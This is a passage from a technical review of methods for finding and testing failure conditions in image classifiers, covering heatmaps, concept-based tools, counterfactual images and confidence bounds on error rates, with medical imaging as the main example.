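Attaoui and colleagues also tested whether people can name a shared cause. They showed 19 doctoral students images from SAFE's groups and asked what the images had in common. The students answered correctly 89% of the time when shown five images, but only 74% of the time when shown 15. The larger sets may have been harder because they were more likely to include an image that didn't fit, but with so few students the difference could be chance. The students also chose from a list of possible causes, which made their task easier than that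 of an engineer who has no such list.

A larger comparison suggests that heatmaps may group errors poorly. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, tested 99 combinations of methods on six networks, including ones that predict a steering angle or detect a child left in a car. They added known causes of failure to the images, such as noise, blur, darkness and wrong scaling, and measured each group's purity, the share of its images with the same cause. Median purity was 80% for methods that used a general image network without further training, and 65% for a set of methods that included all those based on heatmaps.

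According to the researchers, blur and noise affect every pixel, so they have no location for a heatmap to mark. Two blurred faces may produce different heatmaps because one has a shadow on the mouth and the other on the eyes. The tool then puts them in different groups, although blur caused both errors.

This can't be the whole explanation, because purity reached 99% on the gaze, closed-eye and head-position networks when the researchers combined HUDD's heatmaps with DBSCAN and a better method of compressing the data. The heatmap version's weakness was that it missed causes, which is worse for a safety analysis than impure groups. When some causes were rarer than others, it found 68% of the causes, while the same method with VGG-16 found 93%. On errors that the researchers had not planted, the heatmap version had the purest groups of all, at 92% compared with 87%, but it found 91% of the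 causes, while the VGG-16 version found all of them.

None of the methods reliably found causes that accounted for less than 5% of the errors. The best method also produced about six groups for every cause it found, so an engineer has to recognize which groups share a cause.

### The COVID-19 X-ray classifiers

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups reported classifiers that detected the disease on chest X-rays with near-perfect accuracy. The X-rays of infected patients often came from a different collection than those of other patients. A widely used source of negative examples was the public collection from the chest-drain study, which hospitals had gathered years before the pandemic. A network could do very well on such data by learning to tell the collections apart instead of detecting the disease.

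In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks on data of this kind. The networks did extremely well on held-out X-rays from the same collections and much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The drop showed that the networks were unreliable but didn't show why, because new hospitals have different scanners and different patients, either of which could have caused it.

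The heatmaps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the letters that radiographers place on a film to show left and right. DeGrave and colleagues then used other methods to check whether the networks relied on these features. They trained a generator to make negative X-rays look positive to a network, and the generator altered the markers and the borders. When they swapped markers between X-rays, the networks' scores changed.

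The heatmaps were useful because the researchers already had strong reasons to suspect the data, given the mismatched collections and the poor results elsewhere. They could also recognize a marker when a heatmap highlighted one. Heatmaps that highlighted only the lungs would not have shown that the networks were sound, because the collections could also differ in the brightness or contrast of the lungs themselves.

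### Planted signals and users who don't know about them

A hospital that buys a classifier may not know which spurious features to look for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help in that situation. They used three sets of images: hand X-rays, from which a model estimates how mature the bones are, X-rays of arthritic knees, and photographs of dogs. To these they added spurious signals, which were a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each signal appeared only on images of one class. For example, every X-ray of a prepubescent child's hand carried the tag.

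They then confirmed that the models used the signal. For a signal *s* that goes with class *j*, they measured

$$P\big(f(x+s)=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\big)$$

This is the probability that a model *f* switches to class *j* when someone adds the signal to an image *x* that the model had assigned to another class. The researchers called a model spurious if the probability was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class. This step makes the experiment informative because they knew which explanations were right.

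The tests covered three types of explanation. The first was heatmaps, which came from four methods: input gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM was not tested. The second type, TCAV, measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user chooses. The third ranks the training images by their influence on a given prediction.

For heatmaps, the researchers measured similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table shows how closely heatmaps of hand X-rays matched an ideal heatmap that marks only the planted signal:

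| Heatmap method | Tag, model uses it | Tag, model doesn't use it | Blur, model uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

All four methods marked the tag when the model relied on it (first column), but they also marked it, only somewhat less strongly, when the model ignored it. A user who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the model used it. On the dog photographs, the input-gradient heatmaps even matched the tag slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71).

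The heatmaps did worse with blur, barely matching the blurred area even when the model relied on it and the researchers knew where it was. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes if someone thought to test for them. It also had trouble with blur, but it gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps.

A spurious model is hardest to detect from heatmaps when the images don't contain the signal. A hospital would face this problem if it checked the bone-age model only on its own X-rays, which have no tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of spurious and normal models on such images and concluded that they gave no warning. However, for three of the four methods, the similarity on hand X-rays was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' own scale, so the heatmaps did differ. This difference is still of little use to a hospital, because it has no normal model to compare with its own,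 and two normal models might differ just as much.

Guided backpropagation is an exception, with a similarity of 0.75. Earlier research found that methods of its type can produce nearly the same heatmap whatever the network's upper layers have learned. That would explain why it scored best at finding the tag and worst on false alarms.

### The user study

Similarity scores can't show what a person would notice, so the researchers also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with one type of explanation or none, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for use. The researchers told only one group that the model might rely on spurious signals. The median ratings were:

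| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Spurious model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Among participants who had not been told about possible spurious signals, every type of explanation lowered the median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3. A 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital is unlikely to reject a product because its reviewers were undecided. Influential training images lowered the rating of the normal model by the same amount, so they may have made people more doubtful in general. Only participants who used TCAV and knew about possible spurious signals gave the spurious model a median rating below 3.

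The participants were not radiologists or safety engineers, and a quarter of them had no familiarity with machine learning, so experts might do better. But dog photographs are much easier to judge than X-rays, and a text tag on a dog is about as obvious as a spurious feature can be.

### The reply: the information is there

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected that similarity scores for different types of explanation aren't comparable and are hard to interpret. In one of their tests, even heatmaps of pure noise scored above 0.96. They replaced the human reader with a second classifier, which classifies each explanation as coming from a spurious or a normal model.

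For each planted signal, the researchers trained 100 spurious models and 100 normal ones. They then trained a second classifier to tell the two types apart, using explanations from 70 models of each type, and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The reasoning comes from information theory. If the second classifier is as good as any classifier could be, its average loss *ℓ*, measured in bits, is

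$$\ell\simeq 1-D_{JS}$$

where *D<sub>JS</sub>*, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the explanations of spurious models differ from those of normal models. It is 0 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. In practice the classifiers weren't good enough for this to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead. A low score can therefore mean that the second classifier was too weak, and not that the explanations contained nothing.

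The images were simple computer-drawn shapes, flat in one dataset and three-dimensional in the other. The planted signals were a small square, a stripe, and noise across the whole image:

| Explanation | Flat shapes: square, stripe, noise | 3D shapes: square, stripe, noise |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (integrated gradients) | 0.80, 0.83, 0.72 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.99 |
| Influential training images | 0.89, 0.88, 0.80 | 0.68, 0.87, 0.70 |
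| Concepts | 0.72, 0.71, 0.74 | 0.60, 0.72, 0.57 |

Every score is above 0.5. The heatmaps of 3D shapes revealed the spurious models even on images without the signal, from a class that had never appeared with it, though a person looking at those heatmaps would see nothing wrong. Like blur, noise affects every pixel, yet on the 3D shapes the heatmaps revealed it 99% of the time.

The two papers' findings are compatible, because a heatmap can contain a trace of the signal that a program can learn to detect and still be useless to a radiologist. Adebayo and colleagues measured whether a heatmap visibly points to the signal and whether people act on it, while Cardozo and colleagues measured whether the explanation contains any such trace.

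The word "unknown" in the reply's title also needs qualifying. The second classifier had no label for the signal in each image, but it learned from 140 models that the researchers had sorted by whether they relied on that signal. A hospital that has bought one model has no such set to train on. The result would be more useful if a classifier trained on models that rely on tags could also recognise models that rely on stripes or blur, because a developer could then train it on known signals and use it to detect reliance on unknown ones. The second classifier may also have detected something other than reliance on the signal. The researchers tuned the spurious models to rely on the signal as strongly as possible, and that training could have had other effects that left traces in the heatmaps.

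### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' markings

Another way to judge a heatmap is to ask a radiologist to outline the disease and measure how well the two areas overlap. A common measure is intersection over union:

$$IoU=\frac{|H\cap R|}{|H\cup R|}$$

*H* is the area the heatmap marks and *R* is the area the radiologist outlined. If the heatmap covers 300 pixels, the outline covers 100, and 75 pixels lie in both, the score is 75/325, or 0.23.

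*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui et al., 2022) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists' outlines of findings. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven were significantly worse than a human expert who marked the same X-rays. The gap between Grad-CAM and the human was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Grad-CAM also located disease better when the classifier was more confident, so its heatmaps are probably least dependable on borderline cases.

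In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) measured overlap. They also checked whether scrambling the network's weights changed the heatmaps, as it should, and whether two networks trained for the same task gave similar heatmaps. All eight methods they tested failed at least one check. Networks trained to locate pneumothorax and pneumonia did so better than any of the heatmaps.

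Poor overlap may mean that the classifier relied on something other than the disease, or that the heatmap is inaccurate. The coarse grid alone can produce a low score. If a nodule fills a quarter of one cell and the heatmap marks exactly that cell, the overlap is only 0.25, even though the heatmap is as accurate as the grid allows.

A classifier that relied entirely on chest drains could produce heatmaps that overlap well with a radiologist's outline of a pneumothorax, because a drain often runs through the same part of the chest as the trapped air. A reviewer would probably approve those heatmaps. A high average overlap therefore shouldn't count in a safety case as evidence that a classifier responds to the disease.

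### What a heatmap can justify

A heatmap can justify adding a candidate condition to the list. How much it should raise anyone's suspicion depends on how often heatmaps mark the same feature for models that don't use it. Suppose a team thinks there is a 20% chance that its model relies on a hospital tag. Suppose also that heatmaps mark the tag for 80% of models that rely on it and for 60% of models that don't. Seeing the tag marked then raises the chance to

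$$\frac{0.2\times0.8}{0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.6}=25\%$$

That is enough to make the tag worth testing, and not nearly enough to blame it for the errors.

A team can learn more from heatmaps by choosing the images carefully. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing them on images that contain the suspected feature, and for the class associated with it. In their experiment, that means computing heatmaps for the "before puberty" score on X-rays with the tag. The team should also make heatmaps for images the classifier got right. If the heatmaps highlight the tag in 70% of the errors and 70% of the correct answers, the highlighting doesn't distinguish the two. HUDD and SAFE group only the errors, so the engineer has to make this comparison.

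The candidate also has to be a property of the films, not just a location in the image. A hospital can't act on knowing only that the model responds to the upper left corner. If the candidate is "films with a left-right marker in the upper left corner", staff can count those films, cover the marker and run the classifier again.

A heatmap that doesn't mark a feature is much weaker evidence than one that does. Suppose heatmaps suggest a reliance on blur for 10% of the models that rely on it and 5% of those that don't. A team that thought there was a 20% chance its model relied on blur should still put the chance at 19% after seeing no sign of it. Clean heatmaps therefore can't justify ruling out blur, darkness, a missing drain or any other possible cause of failure.

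## Explaining failures with concepts, rules and counterfactual images

A heatmap leaves people to guess which property of the marked area matters. Other methods show the property more directly, either by stating it as a rule or a list of named concepts, or by generating a second version of the image in which the property has changed.

### Barlow: rules for photographs

SEDE can produce rules such as "head turned more than 50°" because a simulator records the settings of every image it generates. Photographs have no such record, so *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2021) uses a second neural network to supply the attributes. Its method, Barlow, then looks for attributes that separate the classifier's errors from its correct answers.

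The second network is robust, meaning its developers trained it to withstand small pixel changes chosen to do the most harm. Just before its output, it describes each image with 2,048 numbers, called features. In robust networks, these tend to respond to things people recognise, such as a dog's collar. To find out what a feature responds to, an engineer looks at the images in which it is highest, at heatmaps of those images, and at copies that a program has altered to raise the feature further.

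Barlow works on one class at a time:

1. It collects all images of the class to study misses, or all images that the classifier assigned to the class to study false alarms.
2. It keeps the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the classifier was wrong.
3. It fits a decision tree, which splits the images by asking whether a feature is above or below a threshold. The tree asks at most three questions in a row.
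4. It reports a branch as a rule if the branch has a high enough error rate and contains enough of the errors. In the experiments, the error rate had to be 10 percentage points above that of the whole class, and the branch had to contain 20% of the errors.

The share of all errors that fall in a branch is its coverage. In one example, a standard classifier got 30.9% of purses wrong, and the tree split them by a feature that responds to buckles. The classifier had about 1,300 images of purses, which gives roughly these counts:

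| Purses | Images | Errors | Error rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low buckle feature | 615 | 257 | 41.8% | 64% |
| High buckle feature | 685 | 144 | 21.0% | 36% |
| All | 1,300 | 401 | 30.9% | 100% |

Singla and colleagues report an increase of 10.9 points for purses without a visible buckle relative to all purses. Identifying a failure condition requires comparing them with purses that have a visible buckle, and that gap is 21 points.

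The tree would be useless for predicting individual errors, because the classifier gets most purses right even without a buckle. The researchers therefore score a tree by the average error rate of its branches, weighted by coverage:

$$\sum_l ER(l)\times EC(l)=0.418\times0.64+0.210\times0.36\approx0.343$$

At least one branch must have an error rate of 34.3% or higher. That is only 3.4 points above the overall rate of 30.9%, so the buckle accounts for a modest part of the classifier's errors on purses.

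An engineer still has to decide what kind of problem a rule describes. The same classifier's error rate on monasteries was 25 points higher than usual when the picture lacked greenery. Greenery is a spurious feature because it has nothing to do with being a monastery, and the remedy is to add training images of monasteries in other surroundings. A buckle is part of many purses, but the classifier may depend on it too much, so Singla and colleagues suggest covering the buckles in some training images.

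People can usually describe the features. Fourteen machine learning practitioners at Microsoft each examined two classes. Ten could describe the features for both classes, and the other four could for only one. Those four had trouble with features that responded to several things at once, such as sky and wires, or couldn't tell how an image's appearance related to the feature's value.

The buckle rule is only a candidate condition. Barlow chose the feature and threshold using the same images it used to measure the error rate. These were also the classifier's training images, because the validation set had only 50 per class, so the error rate on new photographs may be quite different. The feature also comes from another network, so the classifier may not respond to buckles at all. Purses without buckles may more often be soft cloth bags, which could be hard to recognise for other reasons.

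### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model avoids the second network by building named concepts into the classifier. Its first part, *g*, estimates from the image whether each concept on a fixed list is present. For a skin lesion, the list might include "irregular border" and "blue-white veil", a hazy bluish patch that can indicate melanoma. Its second part, *f*, predicts the label from these concepts alone:

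$$\hat y=f(g(x))$$

Developers need training images labeled with concepts as well as diagnoses. Anyone can then change a concept by hand and see how the prediction changes, which researchers call an intervention. If switching the blue-white veil from absent to present changes the prediction from "benign" to "melanoma", the model may have missed a melanoma because it failed to detect the veil.

The concepts have to mean what their names suggest. If *g* passes on exact probabilities, *f* can learn to use extra information hidden in them. For example, a probability of 0.31 instead of 0.34 for "irregular border" might come to encode something about the camera. Passing on only yes or no reduces this leakage. *CB-SLICE*, by Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, does this when using these models to find and describe groups of errors.

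### How CB-SLICE names a group of errors

The program first looks for concepts that could have caused the errors. For each misclassified image, it sets concept *i* to absent and then to present, and measures how much the prediction changes:

$$T_i=(1-\hat c_i)\,D_{KL}(\hat y_{i=0}\,\|\,\hat y)+\hat c_i\,D_{KL}(\hat y_{i=1}\,\|\,\hat y)$$

Here *ĉ<sub>i</sub>* is the model's probability that the concept is present, and *D<sub>KL</sub>* measures how far the new prediction is from the original one. Suppose the model gives a veil a probability of 0.2, treats it as absent, and predicts a 20% chance of melanoma. Setting the veil to absent changes nothing. Setting it to present raises the chance of melanoma to 80%. This gives a *D<sub>KL</sub>* of 0.83 and a score of 0.2 × 0.83 = 0.17.

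If the model had given the veil a probability of only 0.01, the score would have been 0.008. A concept that is present but that the model gives a very low probability can therefore get a low score, even though such mistakes are especially likely to cause silent failures.

For each class, CB-SLICE averages the scores over the errors and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts. It then clusters the errors by the model's predictions for these concepts, using a mixture model, as Domino does. Two extra terms favour clusters whose members share both true and predicted concepts, and therefore the same mistakes.

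To name a cluster, CB-SLICE intervenes on the concepts again and measures how much each change affects an image's probability of belonging to the cluster. The concepts with the largest effect become the cluster's keywords, and CB-SLICE marks whether the model predicted each one correctly. These keywords explain why the images are in the same cluster. They usually help explain the error too, because CB-SLICE clustered the images by influential concepts, but an engineer should confirm this by correcting the concept and checking whether the model's answer becomes right.

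The marks help in choosing a remedy. In one test, the model had to add two handwritten digits, and almost all the training images of two ones were red. When the ones weren't red, the model read both digits correctly but got the sum wrong, so the part that reads digits was working and the part that adds them needed more examples of two ones that weren't red. In another cluster, the model read a 3 on the right as a 2, so the part that reads digits needed more varied images of 3s.

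### Results against other methods

Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets, each with two known weak groups. Waterbirds has birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, CelebA has portraits of celebrities, MetaShift has cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, and MNIST-Sum has the pairs of digits. The table shows average precision at 10 for bottleneck models whose two parts were trained one after the other:

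| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| CelebA | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| MetaShift | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

CB-SLICE did best on three datasets and tied with GEORGE on MetaShift. Part of its lead comes from clustering only the errors, as Konforti and colleagues acknowledge. Calculated from the model's accuracy on each group, sorting the errors by their true label, without clustering, would give a precision of about 0.66 on MNIST-Sum, higher than every competitor in the table, and about 0.59 on Waterbirds. CB-SLICE does better than this simple sorting, but by much less than it beats most of the competitors.

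CB-SLICE also had more chances to match each known weakness because it produced 7 to 16 groups on these models, while Domino, whose number of groups was set by an automatic criterion, produced 2 to 6.

The names are harder to evaluate because the researchers judged them by looking at examples. In one Waterbirds cluster, the model mistook land birds for water birds after wrongly predicting "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds, so the wrong size prediction is a plausible cause. The background alone doesn't explain the errors, since the model correctly classified about 80% of land birds on water.

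### What CB-SLICE can't find

CB-SLICE can identify a cause only if it is on the concept list. In the Waterbirds test, the researchers added the four backgrounds to the list, and in MNIST-Sum they added "red". A hospital that doesn't suspect that chest drains affect its classifier would have no reason to include them. The errors might still form a cluster, but its keywords would be whichever listed concepts happened to correlate with a missing drain.

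The method also requires a concept bottleneck model, which most deployed classifiers are not. A team could train one on the same data as a stand-in, but it may fail under different conditions. An ordinary network correctly classified 75% of water birds on land, compared with 48% for the bottleneck model in the table. For dogs indoors, the figures were 76% and 48%. An accurate explanation of the stand-in's failures may therefore be wrong for the deployed classifier.

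### How a counterfactual image is made

A counterfactual image can show an influence that nobody thought to list. Alex DeGrave, who led the study of COVID-19 X-ray classifiers, used such images to study skin cancer classifiers with Cai and colleagues in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023). For each classifier, they trained a generator to turn a photograph of a lesion into one version that the classifier calls benign and another it calls malignant.

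The generator learns by minimising a sum of three penalties:

$$L_G=\lambda_1L_{\text{real}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{target}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{rec}}$$

The first is high if a discriminator can tell the image from a real photograph. The second is high if the classifier's output is far from the requested one. The third is high if running the altered image back through the generator doesn't recover the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

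The researchers set the first two weights to 1 and the third to 3. They used 100 for the third in an earlier version and lowered it until people could see the differences. The resulting change is therefore not the smallest one that alters the classifier's answer, and the number of differences a reader finds depends partly on this setting.

They also changed the discriminator. The earlier one compared each generated image with real images that received the same prediction. If lesions that a classifier labels malignant tend to be on older people, such a discriminator would reward the generator for adding wrinkles, even if the classifier did not use them. The new discriminator compares generated images with real images of every kind, which removes this reward.

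### Dermatologists examine five classifiers

The study covered five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two came from the smartphone apps Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two were the academic models DeepDerm and ModelDerm, and the fifth imitated the winner of a public competition. The researchers needed each network's weights, and they extracted those of the two apps from the installation files. Some other developers refused to share theirs.

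Two dermatologists compared the benign and malignant versions of each lesion without knowing which was which or which classifier was involved. They compared two generated images, instead of a generated image and the original, which kept them from reporting traces that the generator leaves on every image. They first described the differences in their own words. After each dermatologist had examined 100 pairs, the researchers turned these descriptions into a list to choose from, but the dermatologists could still add new descriptions.

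The study used 100 dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifying instrument, and 92 ordinary photographs. It included an image only if the generators produced usable pairs for all five classifiers. This requirement makes the classifiers easier to compare, but may exclude the unusual lesions on which they are most likely to fail.

For every classifier, the most common difference was the darkness of the lesion. The classifiers usually rated darker lesions as more likely to be malignant, as dermatologists do. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which its training data did not include.

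Other influences had less to do with the disease. Hair around the lesion was usually associated with the benign version in dermoscopic images, but sometimes with the malignant one in ordinary photographs. Prominent skin grooves shifted the predictions of Scanoma and ModelDerm towards benign. In ordinary photographs, darker skin around the lesion was consistently associated with the malignant version, most often for the competition model, which had been trained only on images of light skin. The images can't show whether the cause was skin tone or lighting.

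DeGrave and colleagues checked their finding about colour by recolouring 20,260 real images without a generator. Making the images pinker shifted DeepDerm's predictions towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, as the counterfactual images had suggested. This is strong evidence for the effect of colour. The researchers had no reliable way to add hair or skin grooves without changing anything else, so their findings about those features rest on the generated images.

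These influences have not yet been shown to be failure conditions. A pink tint raises Scanoma's score, but finding out whether it causes false alarms requires comparing false alarm rates on pink and ordinary images of benign lesions. The researchers also used counterfactual images to explain individual errors. Scanoma classified one benign lesion as malignant partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves. This suggests "benign lesion on smooth skin" as a candidate failure condition, but doesn't show how often it leads to an error.

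Realistic counterfactual images can still give the wrong explanation. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), six radiologists rated 100 mammograms from which a generator had removed the lesions, and some images received top marks for realism from all six. The study deliberately did not compare the classifier's predictions on matched pairs, so the ratings are evidence that the images look realistic, but not of what the classifier relies on. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) makes counterfactual images using only the classifier, and leaves open whether clinicians find them useful for an audit.

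### When changing one concept changes another

In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) built a generator with a control for each of seven concepts that dermatologists score, rather than ask doctors to name the differences afterwards. They moved one control from 0 to 1, left the other six alone, and recorded how the classifier's melanoma score changed.

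The controls weren't independent. As measured by a separate model that recognises the concepts, the pigmentation control increased pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations but the blue-white veil by 7.2. A classifier that relied only on the veil would therefore respond to the pigmentation control. Only four of the seven controls affected their own concept more than any other control did.

The researchers tested whether the method could still give the right answer by training classifiers to detect a single concept each, so that they knew what each one should respond to. Their first attempt failed for the veil. Hardly any images had a veil, and the images with high and low veil scores differed more in their blood vessels. The classifier had probably learned to detect blood vessels instead, so the test itself was faulty.

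They then paired images that differed in one concept and were similar in the other six. With these pairs, the method identified the right concept for all 16 classifiers, compared with 11 for TCAV. It also identified the right concept for all 12 classifiers trained with labels from a second model, though these covered only three concepts.

In a second, less reassuring check, Rahman and colleagues trained 18 classifiers on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, so the classifiers could learn nothing real about the disease. The researchers' standard statistical test still found a significant positive response in 13% of cases. An auditor who finds a significant response in a real classifier should therefore check how strongly one trained on shuffled labels responds to the same change.

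The real melanoma classifiers passed this comparison for pigmentation. Their average response was about four times that of the shuffled ones, and the response appeared in all 15 classifiers trained on one dataset and all 6 trained on another. However, the pictures were only 128 pixels wide, and no dermatologist checked whether they showed the intended concepts.

### Does the description have to match the mechanism?

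An explanation is faithful if it describes what the classifier responds to. Konforti and colleagues argue that descriptions from a separate language model are often not faithful, because that model has no access to the classifier's workings. For example, Domino described one group of women whom the classifier had labelled as men as "man", and another method described the group as "native". The first description repeats the classifier's wrong label, and the second has no clear connection to that label.

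In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) group all test images by their surroundings and give ten from each group to GPT-5 mini, which lists what the images have in common. For a group of dog photographs, it might list "furniture, lying down, indoors". Neither step uses the classifier's errors, which are considered only when someone calculates each group's error rate. The method found blur and other disturbances that the researchers had added to the dog photographs. For images of military vehicles, where the surroundings varied less, the descriptions overlapped, and the researchers concluded that the results don't yet justify full automation.

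But a description that predicts errors on new images is useful even if it doesn't identify their cause. In the chest X-ray experiment by Liu and colleagues, the word "portable" pointed to frontal films, although the errors came from wrong training labels. If portable films have a higher error rate, a hospital can send them to a radiologist without knowing why the classifier fails on them.

A condition that is correlated with failures but doesn't cause them can become less useful for finding them when circumstances change. Suppose a classifier often misses disease on frontal films, whichever machine took them. Sending portable films to a radiologist would cover about 90% of those misses in a hospital that takes 90% of its frontal films with portable machines, but only about 20% in a hospital that takes 20% of them that way.

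Repairing the classifier requires knowing more about the cause of its failures. Adding portable films to the training data wouldn't help if their labels were wrong too. Even a faithful explanation may not predict errors, because a classifier can respond to a pink tint without making more errors on pink images. A team can start from a description that predicts errors if it wants to restrict use, but before retraining it should also look for evidence of the mechanism, for example by making a controlled change to the image.

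| Method | Access needed | Form of output | Main way of misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | Labelled images, the classifier's answers, and a robust network suited to such images | Rule with an error rate and coverage | The feature merely accompanies the cause, or people misname it |
| CB-SLICE | A concept bottleneck model and images with concept labels | Keywords for each group of errors | The cause isn't on the list, or the bottleneck model is only a stand-in |
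| Counterfactual images, as made by DeGrave and colleagues | The classifier's weights, many images, and experts to compare the results | Pairs of images with named differences | Several properties change together, or an influence on the score has no effect on errors |
| Description by a separate model | Labelled images and the classifier's answers | Words or sentences for each group | The words fit the images but don't predict the errors |

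## Testing whether a suspected condition raises the error rate

Expert lists, slice discovery, heatmaps and concepts all produce candidate conditions, and many of these are wrong. To test one, a team describes it precisely, collects new examples with and without it, and compares the classifier's error rates on the two groups. If the rates differ, the team tries to change only the condition, to find out whether it causes the errors.

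### Describing the condition precisely

"The patient is rotated" is too vague to test, because readers will disagree about whether a slight turn counts. A better version is "the inner end of one collarbone lies at least twice as far from the middle of the spine as the other". Two people should then sort the same films separately, without seeing the classifier's answers.

Suppose they sort 200 films. Both call 30 of them rotated, both call 150 straight, and each calls 10 rotated that the other calls straight. They agree on 90% of the films, but two people who each picked a fifth of the films at random would agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

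$$\kappa=\frac{0.90-0.68}{1-0.68}=0.69$$

Many researchers would accept this value, but each reader disagrees with a quarter of the other's "rotated" labels. The team should review the 20 disputed films and tighten the definition of "rotated" before it measures error rates. It should also decide in advance which kind of error to count, which examples to compare with, and how large a difference would matter. Otherwise it can make whichever choices give the result it hoped for.

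### Why the examples have to be fresh

Suppose a program examines 200 groups of 50 films, and the classifier's true error rate is 10% in every group. Some groups will have more errors by chance, and the worst one will usually have an error rate of 22% or more. If the team tests that group again on the same films, it will find the same rate, but on new films of the same kind, the rate will probably fall to about 10%.

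The test needs held-out data, meaning examples that were not used to train the classifier or identify the suspected condition. Bissoto and colleagues used 22,263 chest X-rays to form their groups and measured performance on another 22,281. They also removed the true diagnosis from Domino's formula, so the program could assign a new X-ray to a group before anyone had diagnosed it.

All films of one patient have to go into the same set, or the new films will include near-copies of the old ones. If a team rewrites the condition after seeing the test results, it needs a fresh set to test the new wording.

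### How uncertain a measured failure rate is

If a classifier fails on 20 of 100 fresh cases, the true failure rate could easily be higher or lower than 20%. Bissoto and colleagues used Wilson's formula to calculate a 95% confidence interval. If researchers repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. With a measured rate *p̂*, *n* cases and *z* = 1.96, the interval is

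$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

If a classifier fails on 20 of 100 cases that meet the suspected condition, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate under that condition is 13% to 29%. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about four times as many cases.

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

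$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx0.01$$

If a classifier has no failures in 300 cases, its failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The upper limit after *n* cases without a failure is approximately 3/*n*, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 such cases. One failure in 300 cases raises the limit from about 1% to 1.6%.

Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, argue that a hazard analysis should use an upper bound on the error probability instead of the measured rate. If a test of 300 cases produced no errors, an engineer would enter 1% rather than zero. They hoped to calculate bounds from the training data, but acknowledged that such bounds for deep networks still differed from measured errors by orders of magnitude. A bound calculated from fresh test cases is more practical.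 Either bound applies only if the training or test cases used to calculate it resemble those in deployment.

The cases must also be independent, and 300 video frames of ten pedestrians are not. If a detector finds a person in one frame, it will probably find the same person in the next. With 30 frames per person and a correlation of 0.5 between frames, the effective number of cases is

$$\frac{300}{1+(30-1)\times0.5}\approx19$$

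and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 14%.

Hospital data have the same problem when one patient has several X-rays. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, measured its effect by shuffling the recorded race among patients, so that any difference between groups was due to chance. A sound test at the 5% level should then find a significant difference about 5% of the time. For false alarm rates, a test that treated every image as independent found one 52% of the time, compared with 5% for a test that repeatedly drew random samples of patients and kept each patient's images together.

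### Comparing cases inside and outside the condition

A 20% failure rate under a condition means little until the team knows the rate without it. Suppose a model misses 20 of 100 diseased patients with the condition and 40 of 400 without it. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of

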